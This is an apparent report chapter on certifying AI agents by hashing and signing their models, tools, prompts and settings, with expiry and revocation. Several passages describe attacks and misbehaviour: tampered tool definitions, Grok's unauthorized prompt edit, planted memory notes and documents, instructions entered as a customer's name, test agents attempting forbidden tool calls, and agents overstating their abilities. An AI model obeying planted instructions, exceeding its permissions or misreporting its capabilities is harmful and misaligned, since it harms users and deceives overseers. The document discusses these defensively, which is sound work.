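Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that publishers sign their definitions, including a version number and the permissions that the tool needs. The client checks the signature and compares the definition with the one the user approved before:

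- A new version needs the user's approval.
- The same version number with different content counts as tampering, and the client asks again.
- With an older version, the client's own policy decides whether to allow it.

An impostor can't produce the publisher's signature, so ETDI can identify a tool's source, which first-use pinning can't do. It also gives all customers the same version number to refer to. However, it requires publishers to manage signing keys and the developers of clients and servers to change their software. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol*, a guide to security tools, still lists ETDI as a proposed extension.

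ETDI doesn't stop a provider that lies. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider secretly makes it search the user's documents while keeping the same version number. ETDI would require a new version for this change, and a tool's definition can include a hash of the technical description of the service behind the tool. But if the provider changes only the code, neither that description nor the old signature will show it.

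A certificate improves on first-use pinning because the first approval no longer depends on whoever installs the tool. A hospital can compare the definitions it receives on the first day with the hashes the assessor recorded. For updates, a valid publisher signature would show that the new version came from the real supplier, although the certificate doesn't cover the update until the assessor has examined it. Zhou would put a hash of the agent's capabilities in the agent's own certificate, so that other systems could check it too.

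### Will routine updates flood the reviewers?

The practical objection to fixing tools is that suppliers update them constantly. Trail of Bits accepts that frequent changes cause alert fatigue, so people approve prompts without reading them or turn the protection off. Almost all of the alerts will also be for harmless changes. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, although the scanner could have missed disguised ones.

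The likely number of alarms depends on which servers an agent uses. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed in some way within 30 days, while 3.3% changed their description. For an agent with ten typical servers, that would be about one changed entry a month and one changed description every three months, which a single reviewer could handle.

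Kraishan's figure is much higher, but it covers only servers with several versions, 51.1% of which had changed what they advertised. Including the registry's other servers, which had published only one version, lowers the share to about 21%. That fits with Bharti's finding that three-quarters of the servers observed over a longer period never changed.

Both studies measured registry entries, and the registry contains no tool definitions. Bharti's descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, so the definitions may well change more often. Also, 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, so a company that depends on one of those servers will see far more alarms than the average suggests. Security may be another reason to choose a steadier supplier. Kraishan found that servers whose entries had changed silently had almost three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code,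 though the study can't establish causation.

A client should check every tool, not just those on the servers that changed most in the past. Bharti calculated that checking the top 5% of servers by past changes would catch only about 20% of later description changes, even among servers already in the registry. Comparing hashes takes almost no computation, so the client can check every tool and alert a person only when a hash doesn't match.

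Software can also do much of the work of sorting updates before a person gets involved. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists the common kinds of update across 515 MCP servers, including new tools, reworded descriptions and extra parameters. The table adds three more kinds and includes a suggested response to each.

| Update | What the client can do by itself | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
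| Different order or spacing of fields | Nothing, because the canonical form gives the same hash | Nothing |
| New tool | Hide it from the model and keep the other tools running | Whether the agent needs it |
| Removed tool | Stop offering it | Whether the agent can still do its certified job |
| Reworded description | Block that tool | Whether the new words ask the model to act differently |
| New optional parameter | Block that tool | What data the agent could now send |
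| New host | Block the server | Who runs the new host |
| New package version | Keep the old version running | What changed in the code |

The last row affects the reviewer's workload most. Only remote servers can change without warning. A pinned local package stays the same until the deployer installs an update, so the reviewer can check updates on a schedule.

Hashing that ignores trivial edits reduces the work further. Cursor's fix asks for approval even after somebody adds a space, which is tolerable for a short file that people rarely edit but would be tiresome for hundreds of tool definitions. The reviewer should also see which field changed, because few people will reread a long definition to find one new sentence.

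Trail of Bits recommends that organisations with frequently updated servers have security engineers review changes centrally. An assessor could do the same for all certificate holders that use the same tool, and publish the hash of each version that passes.

Urgent security patches remain a problem, since keeping the old version may leave a known weakness open. The deployer can switch the tool off until the patched version is reviewed, or install the patch immediately and record that the certificate doesn't cover the new version yet. The scheme's rules and, for some systems, the law determine whether the rest of the approval stays valid in the meantime.

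## Fixing instructions, permissions and reference content

An agent whose model and tools match its certificate can still start behaving differently, because someone can rewrite its instructions or loosen its settings within minutes. A certificate therefore also has to account for the agent's configuration and for the documents and memories the agent reads while it works. The configuration includes skill files, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs them.

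### How changed instructions altered Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, xAI blamed changes to Grok's instructions for three public failures. In February, Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that an unauthorized edit to the prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then made claims about violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The statement gives no end time, but The Decoder's *New York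 Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI quickly disabled the edit.

Whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

In early July, xAI deliberately changed Grok's instructions. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new instructions told Grok to assume some media information is biased. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other software in the system restored outdated instructions. After that, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

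KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology, which describes the cause of the posts as "independent of the underlying language model". A hash of Grok's weights would therefore have matched the certified hash throughout the incident.

xAI tested parts of the instructions separately to find the cause, and blamed three lines in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two look harmless. They asked Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, this led Grok to join in. An assessor who only read the prompt might well have passed those two lines, so the prompt has to be in place during the tests.

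xAI said it would publish the new prompt on GitHub. It soon changed Grok's prompts again. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler joke, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up Musk's. xAI posted details of that change on GitHub too, as Willison noted on July 15.

### Why a published prompt may not be the one in use

Published prompts let outsiders run experiments. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts from different dates. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Changing a prompt therefore doesn't always have the intended effect.

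This method assumes that Grok was using the published prompts, which appears to be false for July 7 and 8. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the line about not being afraid to offend people is missing from the published history. If a certificate had contained the hash of the published file, the file would have matched while Grok was following other instructions.

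xAI updated the GitHub page by hand, and Willison suggests updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would prevent delays and forgotten updates. It might not have caught the July fault, because the outdated instructions came in through a different part of the software. Customers would also still have to trust xAI to publish everything.

Asking the chatbot for its prompt isn't a reliable check either. One user seemed to get Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, to print its instructions, but Willison notes that the model may have printed the ordinary Grok 4 prompt after finding it through a web search.

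Outsiders can compare behaviour instead. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method called Prompt Detective, which requires access to the same model with a known prompt:

1. The tester asks the service and the reference copy the same questions several times each.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each group, and measures how similar the two averages are.
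3. The software then shuffles the answers between the groups many times, to find out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

A clear difference in the answers is evidence that the prompts differ, if everything else is the same. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the prompts match, because an instruction about one topic may not affect answers to questions about others.

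A log of the requests that reach the model is closer to proof. *Agent Behavior Certificate (ABOM)*, the documentation for Shadow, a tool for recording agent releases, describes a certificate that lists the hash of every system prompt found in such a log. If the log had captured Grok's full input in July, the outdated instructions would have produced an unfamiliar hash. But the documentation warns that the certificate can't prove that an authorised release process produced the log, which someone could have written by hand.

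### What a changed prompt does to safety tests

Grok is one product, and its failures came to light because they were extreme. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how prompt changes affected six models in February 2026. Each model acted as an agent in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, with simulated tools that gave access to sensitive data. The researchers asked for forbidden data, often with a trick meant to get around the model's safety training, and counted how often the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

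The three system prompts differed only in their endings. One had no extra text, one told the agent to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to call tools first and use all of them. The table shows the percentage of safe runs, and each figure is based on about 750 runs.

| Model | No extra text | Told to check authorisation | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
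| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

A few sentences moved GPT-5.2 from 16% to 73%. DeepSeek's result was unusual because it made about half as many tool calls when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, and a run without any calls counts as safe.

The endings were designed to push the models in opposite directions, so most everyday edits will probably matter less. But the length of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. The brief instruction about answer length that Anthropic added to Claude Code had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that prompt.

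Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from what the tools return. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but the share of runs in which personal data reached the answer fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM. The researchers were testing their own software, but the result fits its design, which works whether or not the model follows the rules.

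Many safety filters are language models with a prompt, and small edits to that prompt can affect them too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had one version of Claude judge whether other models' answers were harmful, using 12 differently worded prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The study tested benchmark judges rather than product filters, but a filter that works the same way could start blocking far more or far fewer answers after someone rewords its prompt.

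### What a changed framework does

An agent framework, also called a harness or scaffold, is the program that sends instructions to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models with and without frameworks in 60,112 scored tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. Two common designs each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. A third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

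Much of that drop may have occurred because the third design usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the parts on. The effect also varied widely between models. On the flattery test, this framework made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An assessor therefore can't test a model in one framework and estimate its score in another by subtracting a standard amount.

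Tests of ability show a similar pattern. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports a spread of 4.9 points across five frameworks with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the framework fixed. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the choice of model had about five times the effect of the choice of framework. But *ShellBench* (2026), which ran eleven models in five frameworks, found that in Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own average and Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own.

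*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the framework can matter more than the model. On 100 programming tasks, changing the framework reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. But the models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart within each framework, so with 100 tasks, some of the reversals could be due to chance.

The framework's effect may shrink as models improve. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the OpenHands framework solved 13.6 percentage points more tasks than a minimal one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points more with Claude 4 Sonnet. Even so, a certificate should pin the framework's exact version, because a buyer can't predict from the average effect what will happen to a particular agent.

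### Three ways to treat each part

An assessor can treat each part of the configuration and reference content in one of three ways:

- Pin the content. The certificate gives the hash of the exact text or file, or states the exact value of a setting. This suits parts that rarely change and that the test results depended on.
- Pin the rule. The content may change within stated limits, such as "only documents signed by the claims department". Software has to enforce the rule, so the certificate pins that software and its settings.
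- Leave the part free and log it. This suits content that nobody can predict. It prevents nothing, but it lets an investigator find out later what the agent read.

| Part | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Pin the content | One line can change the agent's behaviour |
| Skill files | Pin the content, including scripts | They act as further instructions once loaded |
| Permission list | Pin the content, with every role spelled out | A role can gain new rights while its name stays the same |
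| Safety filters | Pin the version, prompt and threshold | A small edit can change how much they block |
| Sampling settings | Pin the values | The tests measured the agent at those values |
| Spending and step limits | Pin a maximum | A lower limit cannot let the agent spend more |
| Retrieval documents | Pin the rule for accepting them; pin the content of those that set policy | Most collections change often |
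| Stored memory | Pin the rule for what it may contain, and log it | It differs for every user |
| Conversation | Leave free and log | Users decide what to write |

Permission lists need the most care because they often refer to things defined elsewhere. If the list gives the agent the role "finance assistant", an administrator can add payroll access to that role without changing the list. This is the same problem as with the label "assistant-latest", and the assessor can solve it by recording the rights that the role grants.

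Changing a seemingly minor setting, such as a threshold, may change a system's risks even if nobody alters the code or training data. CERRE gives the example of a company that uses AI to screen job applications. Its personnel department uses the vendor's controls to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist.

Research on formatting supports the earlier advice to keep spaces and line breaks in the hashed text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an experiment in which small changes to prompt formatting moved the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 points. The paper says researchers still need to check whether formatting has a similar effect on safety tests, and it recommends that they publish the exact template and sampling settings with their results.

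A maximum on spending or steps protects against runaway costs, but one that is too low can stop the agent halfway through a job. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which the amount of text the model processed nearly doubled over 35 successive releases of one framework, without a significant gain in scores. An update could therefore cause an agent to hit a limit that hasn't changed. The certificate should state both the maximum and the limit that applied during the test.

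### What an agent can do and the context in which it acts

Given the earlier distinction between capabilities and context, a reasonable starting point is to pin what the agent can do and log what it reads. The hash in Zhou's certificate follows this division, so changes to memories and preferences don't affect it.

The system prompt gives the agent no new tools, but Cartagena and Teixeira's results show that it strongly affects which ones the agent tries to use. Zhou's certificate has fields for the model, the tools and various limits, but none for the system prompt. Leaving it out would be a mistake if the certified property depends on the agent's choices.

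Some tools also make the distinction less useful. A certificate can record that an agent may run any code, but, as Zhou acknowledges, this doesn't predict what code the agent will run. To give the permission a definite limit, the assessor can certify a restricted environment for the code, such as one with no network access.

Memory is harder because context can turn into instructions. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent, "From now on, approve my refunds without asking a supervisor", and the agent saves this as a note. If the software loads the note into every later conversation, the note works much like a line in the system prompt, but Zhou's hash would still match.

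A rule can reduce this risk by limiting memory to fixed fields, such as the customer's language and delivery address, and by keeping each customer's notes separate. If the agent needs to save free text, the assessor can plant hostile notes during the test and see whether the agent follows them. The safest limits work outside the model, such as a refund cap that the payment server enforces.

A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents from which the software picks passages for the model to read. If the certificate is tied to a hash of the whole index and staff update the index daily, the approval would end every day. The certificate can instead require each document to have a valid signature from a named department, and pin the program that checks signatures and the settings that control the search. The operator can also record a hash of the index each day, so an investigator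 can later establish which documents the agent had available.

A signature doesn't stop an authorised employee from adding a bad document, or an attacker from using that employee's account. Zhou cites tests on a research assistant from NVIDIA in which planted content always succeeded when there were no defences. Documents that tell the agent what to do, such as the refund policy, are usually few and are better treated as part of the system prompt, with their exact content pinned.

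A prompt template is a system prompt with gaps that software fills in, or optional passages that it includes or leaves out, for each user. xAI publishes Grok's prompts in this form. A copy in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) shows passages that appear only if search or memory is switched on. Two such switches give four possible prompts, and ten give 1,024. A hash of the finished prompt would differ between users even if nobody had changed the template.

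The certificate should therefore fix the prompt template and the rule for what can fill each gap. A gap for the customer's account type might accept only "basic" or "business", and the assessor can test both. A gap for the customer's name needs a length limit and a ban on line breaks, since someone could enter an instruction as a name. The operator then logs the finished prompts.

*AEX* (2026) proposes something similar for AI services that rewrite requests. The service would give the customer a hash of the request as the customer sees it and, optionally, a hash of the request that the service ran. The second hash would help show whether the service had added anything, though the customer would still have to trust the service to hash the right text.

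### Keeping a pinned prompt secret

Many companies treat their system prompts as trade secrets. They can still let an assessor pin one, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text. The assessor reads the prompt, tests the agent and publishes only the hash. If a dispute arises, the company shows the prompt to a court or auditor, who hashes it and compares the result with the published hash.

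A hash doesn't keep text secret if outsiders can guess the text. Suppose the secret is the line "Approve refunds up to N euros", where N is a whole number from 1 to 100,000. Anyone who knows the wording can hash all 100,000 versions in well under a second on an ordinary computer to find the match. A long prompt is also at risk if most of it has leaked, because only the missing details remain to guess. Zhou's proposed log of agent activity stores plain SHA-256 hashes of inputs and outputs to protect privacy, but someone could easily recover a reply such as "yes" or a short account number from its hash.

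The remedy is to add a long random value before hashing. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the formula:

*c* = Hash(*m* ‖ *r*)

Here *m* is the secret text, *r* is the random value and ‖ means joining the two. The certificate contains only *c*. If *r* is 256 random bits, an outsider who guesses the text correctly still can't confirm the guess without also guessing *r*, which has about 10^77 possible values. The company can't later present a different prompt, because it would need another text and random value with the same hash.

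The company has to keep *r* as carefully as the prompt, because nobody can check the hash again without *r*. Each secret also needs its own random value. If the system prompt and the filter settings shared one, revealing it to prove the filter settings would let others test guesses at the prompt against its hash.

Zhou describes a more flexible method for whole certificates. An agent proves that its certificate is valid while revealing only chosen parts, such as its tools but not its model version. Checking such a proof takes about 14 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds for an ordinary certificate.

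Secrecy also keeps the relying party from learning what instructions the prompt contains, though they can confirm that it hasn't changed. The certificate should therefore state in plain words any limit a buyer needs to know, such as the largest refund the agent may approve, even if the rest of the prompt stays hidden.

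## Putting the hashes into one signed certificate

After pinning an agent's model, tools and configuration, an assessor has separate hashes and a set of test results. A certificate puts them all under one signature, so nobody can take a good result from one system and attach it to another.

### A certificate for an agent that ranks CVs

Suppose a company sells an agent called CV Ranker 2.3. A recruiter gives it the applications for a job, and it puts the applicants in order. It runs on one open model and has three tools: `get_job` returns the requirements for a job, `read_cv` returns the text of a CV, and `save_ranking` stores the finished list. An assessor could build its certificate in six steps:

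1. List the components. CV Ranker has seven: the model files, the serving stack, the three tools, the system prompt and the settings.
2. Write each one in canonical form. The tool definitions and settings become JSON with sorted fields, and the model files become a manifest sorted by file name. The system prompt stays exactly as it is.
3. Hash each component.
4. Combine the hashes. The assessor joins the three tool hashes in alphabetical order and hashes the result, which gives one hash for the tools. The model and the configuration each get a hash in the same way. Hashing those three together gives a single top-level hash.
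5. Add what a reader needs to know about the test.
6. Sign the whole text.

The fourth step produces what computer scientists call a Merkle tree. Two of its calculations look like this, where each name stands for that part's hash and ‖ again means joining:

tools = Hash("tools" ‖ `get_job` ‖ `read_cv` ‖ `save_ranking`)

system = Hash("system" ‖ configuration ‖ model ‖ tools)

The label at the front stops anyone from passing off one branch of the tree as another. The signed text might then contain the following, with all hashes invented and shortened for this example.

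| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| System | CV Ranker 2.3, top-level SHA-256 hash a41c… |
| Claim tested | Changing the name on a CV moves the applicant by more than one place in at most 2% of cases |
| Test suite | 1,200 pairs of CVs, version 4, hash 77d0… |
| Results | 18 pairs moved by more than one place (1.5%); raw results and settings, hash 1b6e… |
| Intended use | Ranking up to 20 applications in English for office jobs, with a recruiter who reads every CV |
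| Dates | Tested October 5–9, 2026; issued October 20, 2026; expires April 9, 2027 |
| Assessor | The assessor's name and the identifier of its signing key |
| Revocation address | The web page where the assessor publishes the certificate's current status |

### Tracing a change to one field

Two months later, the supplier of `get_job` changes one field, the tool's description, from "Returns the requirements for a job" to "Returns the requirements for a job and profiles of the current team". The supplier may intend this as an improvement, but an agent that sees those profiles might start to favour applicants who resemble the current team. The certified test measured this kind of bias.

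| Level | Entry | Certified hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Whole system | a41c… | **d7f3…** |
| Branch | Model | 7be0… | 7be0… |
| Component | Model files | 3fa1… | 3fa1… |
| Component | Serving stack | c90d… | c90d… |
| Branch | Tools | 52d8… | **0e96…** |
| Component | `get_job` | b36a… | **f52b…** |
| Component | `read_cv` | 18e7… | 18e7… |
| Component | `save_ranking` | 9f02… | 9f02… |
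| Branch | Configuration | e175… | e175… |
| Component | System prompt | 60bb… | 60bb… |
| Component | Settings | 2d4c… | 2d4c… |

Only three of the eleven hashes change. When the top-level hashes differ, the verifier compares the three branches. The model and configuration match, so the verifier checks only the tools and finds that only `get_job` differs.

The hash of `get_job` can't show which field changed. To find that out, the verifier needs the certified text of the definition, so the assessor should keep the canonical text of every component and give the company a copy. The verifier can hash the stored text to confirm that it is the certified version, then use an ordinary comparison program to find the new words.

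With seven components, a plain list of hashes would work almost as well. A tree is more useful when an agent has hundreds of tools, or when the company wants to reveal only part of the system. To prove that the certificate covers `read_cv`, the company can share that tool's definition, the hashes of the other two tools and the hashes of the other two branches. Anyone can compute the top-level hash from these and compare it with the one in the certificate, without seeing the system prompt.

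### Why the evidence needs hashes too

If the certificate reported only that CV Ranker 2.3 had passed a name-swap test, a reader would know which system the assessor tested but not what the test showed.

The settings matter because moving two places is serious in a list of five applicants but trivial in a list of 200. The test suite's version matters because the assessor could later drop some difficult pairs and keep the suite's name. Scoring rules can matter even more, as they did for Claude Fable 5, whose score depended heavily on how Vals AI counted blocked questions.

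The raw results let a reader check how firm the conclusion is. CV Ranker's 1.5% is below the 2% limit, but a system with a true rate of about 2.2% would still score 1.5% or lower roughly one time in 20. A stricter buyer can also use the raw results to count every pair that moved at all, without asking the assessor to rerun the test.

Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*, describe a format for such evidence. AgentHub is a prototype registry where developers publish agents and other people, or other agents, look for them. It stores each version's manifest under its hash and keeps the evidence in separate records. Each record applies to one version of one agent and contains:

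- the hash of that version's manifest
- the method, including the version of the test software
- the inputs, such as the configuration, the environment and the random seeds (the starting values for any random choices)
- the outputs, each with its own hash
- optionally, signed statements from other parties.

Someone who doubts a record can use these details to rerun the test. The manifest also specifies which kinds of evidence readers should expect and how recent it should be.

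Outside statements are optional, so a vendor can write its own favourable record. CV Ranker's certificate avoids this because the assessor signs the hash of the evidence. The assessor's test software should also write the system's top-level hash into every results file, so that nobody can later claim the results belong to another version.

Pautsch and colleagues have so far tested only AgentHub's search, using 24 requests and eight agents. Text search ranked the right agent first 83% of the time. When the software also interviewed the agents about their abilities, the figure fell to 74% and each search took 101 seconds instead of 0.6. Some agents had misrepresented what they could do. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an agent's own account is a poor substitute for recorded tests.

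If an assessor published all the evidence, a vendor could train its next version on the test CVs. The assessor can instead publish a few sample pairs and the hash of the full suite, and show the rest only to auditors and regulators.

### Zhou's capability-bound certificate

Zhou's certificate is meant for a different moment, when an agent asks another system for access. It extends X.509, the format that secure websites use for their certificates, and contains:

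- an identifier for the agent and one for whoever authorised it
- the agent's public key
- the model's provider, name and version
- a tool manifest with each tool's name, version, hash and permissions
- limits on which models the agent may use, how sensitive its credentials may be, how many requests it may make and how far it may delegate work to other agents
- a commitment about how closely the agent can reproduce its own outputs
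- start and end dates
- the issuer's signature.

The issuer hashes the canonical form of the tool manifest to get the certified hash. When the agent asks for access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the tools the agent has at that moment. Under Zhou's rule, the agent gets access only if the two hashes match. An agent that has gained a web browser since its approval is therefore refused access, even if its key and signature are valid.

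The full check has four phases, and a failure in any of them ends in refusal:

1. The verifier follows the chain of signatures back to an issuer it trusts and confirms that no agent has wider limits than whoever authorised it.
2. It compares the current tool hash with the certified one.
3. It checks that the requested credential is not too sensitive for this agent.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

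These phases do not check the dates or the model, although the certificate contains both. In a trial, however, Zhou's software caught an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 under a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4, so it evidently did more than the published procedure requires. Implementations of the procedure should add both checks.

The comparison adds little computing time. On a computer with Apple's M2 chip, hashing ten tools took about 0.005 milliseconds. Adding signature checks and a log entry brought the total to about 0.62 milliseconds per tool call, while a typical MCP call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. When five agents worked together using real calls to Claude, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a job of about a minute. They caught all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 630 tool calls. This shows that the checks work as designed, but because Zhou chose the attacks,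 it doesn't show that they would stop a determined attacker.

The certificate has two large gaps. First, it identifies the model only by name and version, so a host could quantize the weights without causing a mismatch. Second, a supplier can rewrite a closed-source tool's code unnoticed. Zhou proposes catching such changes by rerunning recorded requests and comparing the answers. An assessor of CV Ranker can close the first gap more directly, because the company holds the model files and can hash them.

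Updates are also a problem. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible at under 0.1 milliseconds each. The signing time is negligible, but an assessor who had to review 520 updates would need far longer. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions, such as any version 2 release of a search tool, or issuing short-lived certificates that renew automatically. Both are reasonable ways to manage access, but if a certificate reports test results, either would let the certificate cover versions that nobody has tested.

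*InterSAGE* (2026) instead has each tool's provider sign a separate credential for the tool, tied to one agent so that another agent can't copy it. A verifier checks that the credential is still valid and that the permissions it requires are within the agent's limits. When a tool changes, only its credential needs replacing. But providers vouch for their own tools, and the credentials don't show that anyone tested the tools together with the model.

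### Proving who an agent is

A certificate can prove an agent's identity without giving evidence of how well the agent works. Similarly, a website certificate shows that a web address belongs to a certain shop, but not that the shop delivers what it sells.

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) states that the issuer must check that the request comes from a platform acting for the agent's owner, and that the owner controls the web domain in the certificate, but does not have to check that the agent's listed capabilities are correct. CV Ranker could therefore get a certificate listing `rank_cvs` even if it ranked people at random.

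The profile's trust levels are easy to misread. Level 3, "Trusted", means that the owner has authorised the agent to make payments and take other high-value actions, but a buyer could mistake it for a test result.

*AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) proposes a certificate that ties an agent's identifier to its owner and permitted actions. The identifier is a SHA-256 hash of the agent's founding document, though it looks like the top-level hash of a tested system. It stays the same each time the certificate is renewed. The certificate has no field for a hash of the model or tools, and the listed reasons for revoking it do not include a change of model. If an assessor identified CV Ranker only by this identifier, the assessment could seem to cover every later version.

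An agent can carry both kinds of certificate. It would log in with the identity certificate, and the relying party would use the assessment to decide whether the agent is good enough for the job. The assessment can include the agent's identifier for convenience, but it still needs the top-level hash. A draft framework in the IETF's archive similarly treats identity, authorization, attestation, evidence and trust as separate layers.

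*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) comes closer to what an assessor needs for the model. It proposes linking the signed answers described earlier to a chain of records that goes back to the training data. The record for a quantized copy gives the largest rounding error in each layer, so a verifier can reject a copy with unusually large errors. The proposal hashes the weights rather than the files, but it doesn't specify the order in which to hash them, so two verifiers could get different hashes for the same model. It also doesn't cover tools or the results of an assessor's tests.

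Other proposed formats or guidance for agents include Messous's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (2026) and work by Huang (2025). In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), a group with members from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, prefer to apply existing standards.

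| Draft | What it covers | Expiry date on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hood | Agent identifier, owner and permitted actions | December 30, 2026 |
| Sharif, identity | Owner, platform, capabilities and trust level | January 26, 2027 |
| Sharif, lifecycle | Training data, weights, quantized copy, deployment and answers | October 2, 2026 |
| Messous | Integrity of the model's parameters, origin of its training data, limits on data access | August 27, 2026 |
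| McGuinness | The running copy of an agent, with its platform, model and runtime environment | January 5, 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | How agents prove their identity and obtain permissions | January 7, 2027 |
| Huang | Capabilities, a model hash or identifier, and endorsements from a certifying authority | December 15, 2025 |

None of these is a standard. An Internet-Draft lasts at most six months, and its author may replace or abandon it at any time. Under the standard notice in Hood's draft, readers should cite such documents only as "work in progress". Huang's draft had a place for a certifying authority's endorsement, which an assessor could have used, but the IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* page now lists the draft as no longer active. A vendor that advertises compliance with a draft should therefore give the version number,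 and a buyer should check that it is still current.

### Expiry dates

A certificate for a pinned system still needs an expiry date, because attackers keep learning new techniques.

Identity certificates can have short lifetimes because software renews them. Hood recommends a lifetime of at most 90 days. Sharif suggests 1 to 24 hours for an agent created for a single task and up to a year for a permanent one. Renewing an assessment takes much more work, because somebody has to repeat at least part of the test.

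That cost gives a vendor a reason to seek new dates without a new test. CV Ranker's certificate makes this harder by stating when the test took place and counting its six months from the last day of testing. An assessor may be tempted to shorten the period to collect more fees, so the scheme's rules should set it. Anyone who controls the clock on the relying party's computer can make an expired certificate look current. Sharif would allow clocks to differ by at most five minutes.

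*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for controlling agents that manage computer infrastructure, also ends a certificate when its evidence is no longer fresh, even if the expiry date has not passed. For CV Ranker, the assessor might accept a six-month-old test of name bias but require a new test against hidden instructions in CVs every two months.

### Revocation

An assessor may need to revoke a certificate, for example after finding a mistake in the test. The relying party's software can check the certificate's status at the revocation address, which returns a signed response. A revoked certificate stays in use until the assessor updates the status and the software checks it again.

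Sharif recommends checking the certificate's status at every interaction and updating that status within 60 seconds. Hood would notify every system that has an open session with the agent, aiming to end those sessions within 30 seconds. An agent that moves money may need such speed, but CV Ranker could check the status before each batch of applications.

The relying party also has to decide what its software does when the address doesn't respond. If the software carries on, an attacker can keep a revoked certificate in use by blocking the address, but if it stops, the same attacker can shut the agent down. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* refuses only high-consequence actions when it can't get a fresh status. CV Ranker should probably stop, since a recruiter can read the CVs without it, but stopping a hospital's alarm system might do more harm than running it on a certificate that may have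 been revoked.

Those who can revoke a certificate can also misuse that power. An assessor might threaten revocation to win a fee dispute, or hold back from revoking to keep a client. A vendor might ask the assessor to revoke an old version so that customers have to buy the new one. Pautsch and colleagues leave open who should have this power, and note that removing left-pad, a trivial npm package, disrupted thousands of projects. Hood recommends that issuers have a process for settling disputes.

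A dated reason makes misuse easier to spot and helps relying parties judge how worried to be. CV Ranker's customers would need to review past rankings if the assessor had found a faulty test, but not if the company had stopped selling the product. AgentHub records every change of status with a time and a reason, and its search is designed to stop offering revoked versions.

Status checks can also compromise the relying party's privacy, because the assessor learns who is using which agent and when. Sharif recommends that issuers support stapling, in which the agent's operator fetches a recent signed status and sends it with the certificate, so the relying party never has to contact the issuer.

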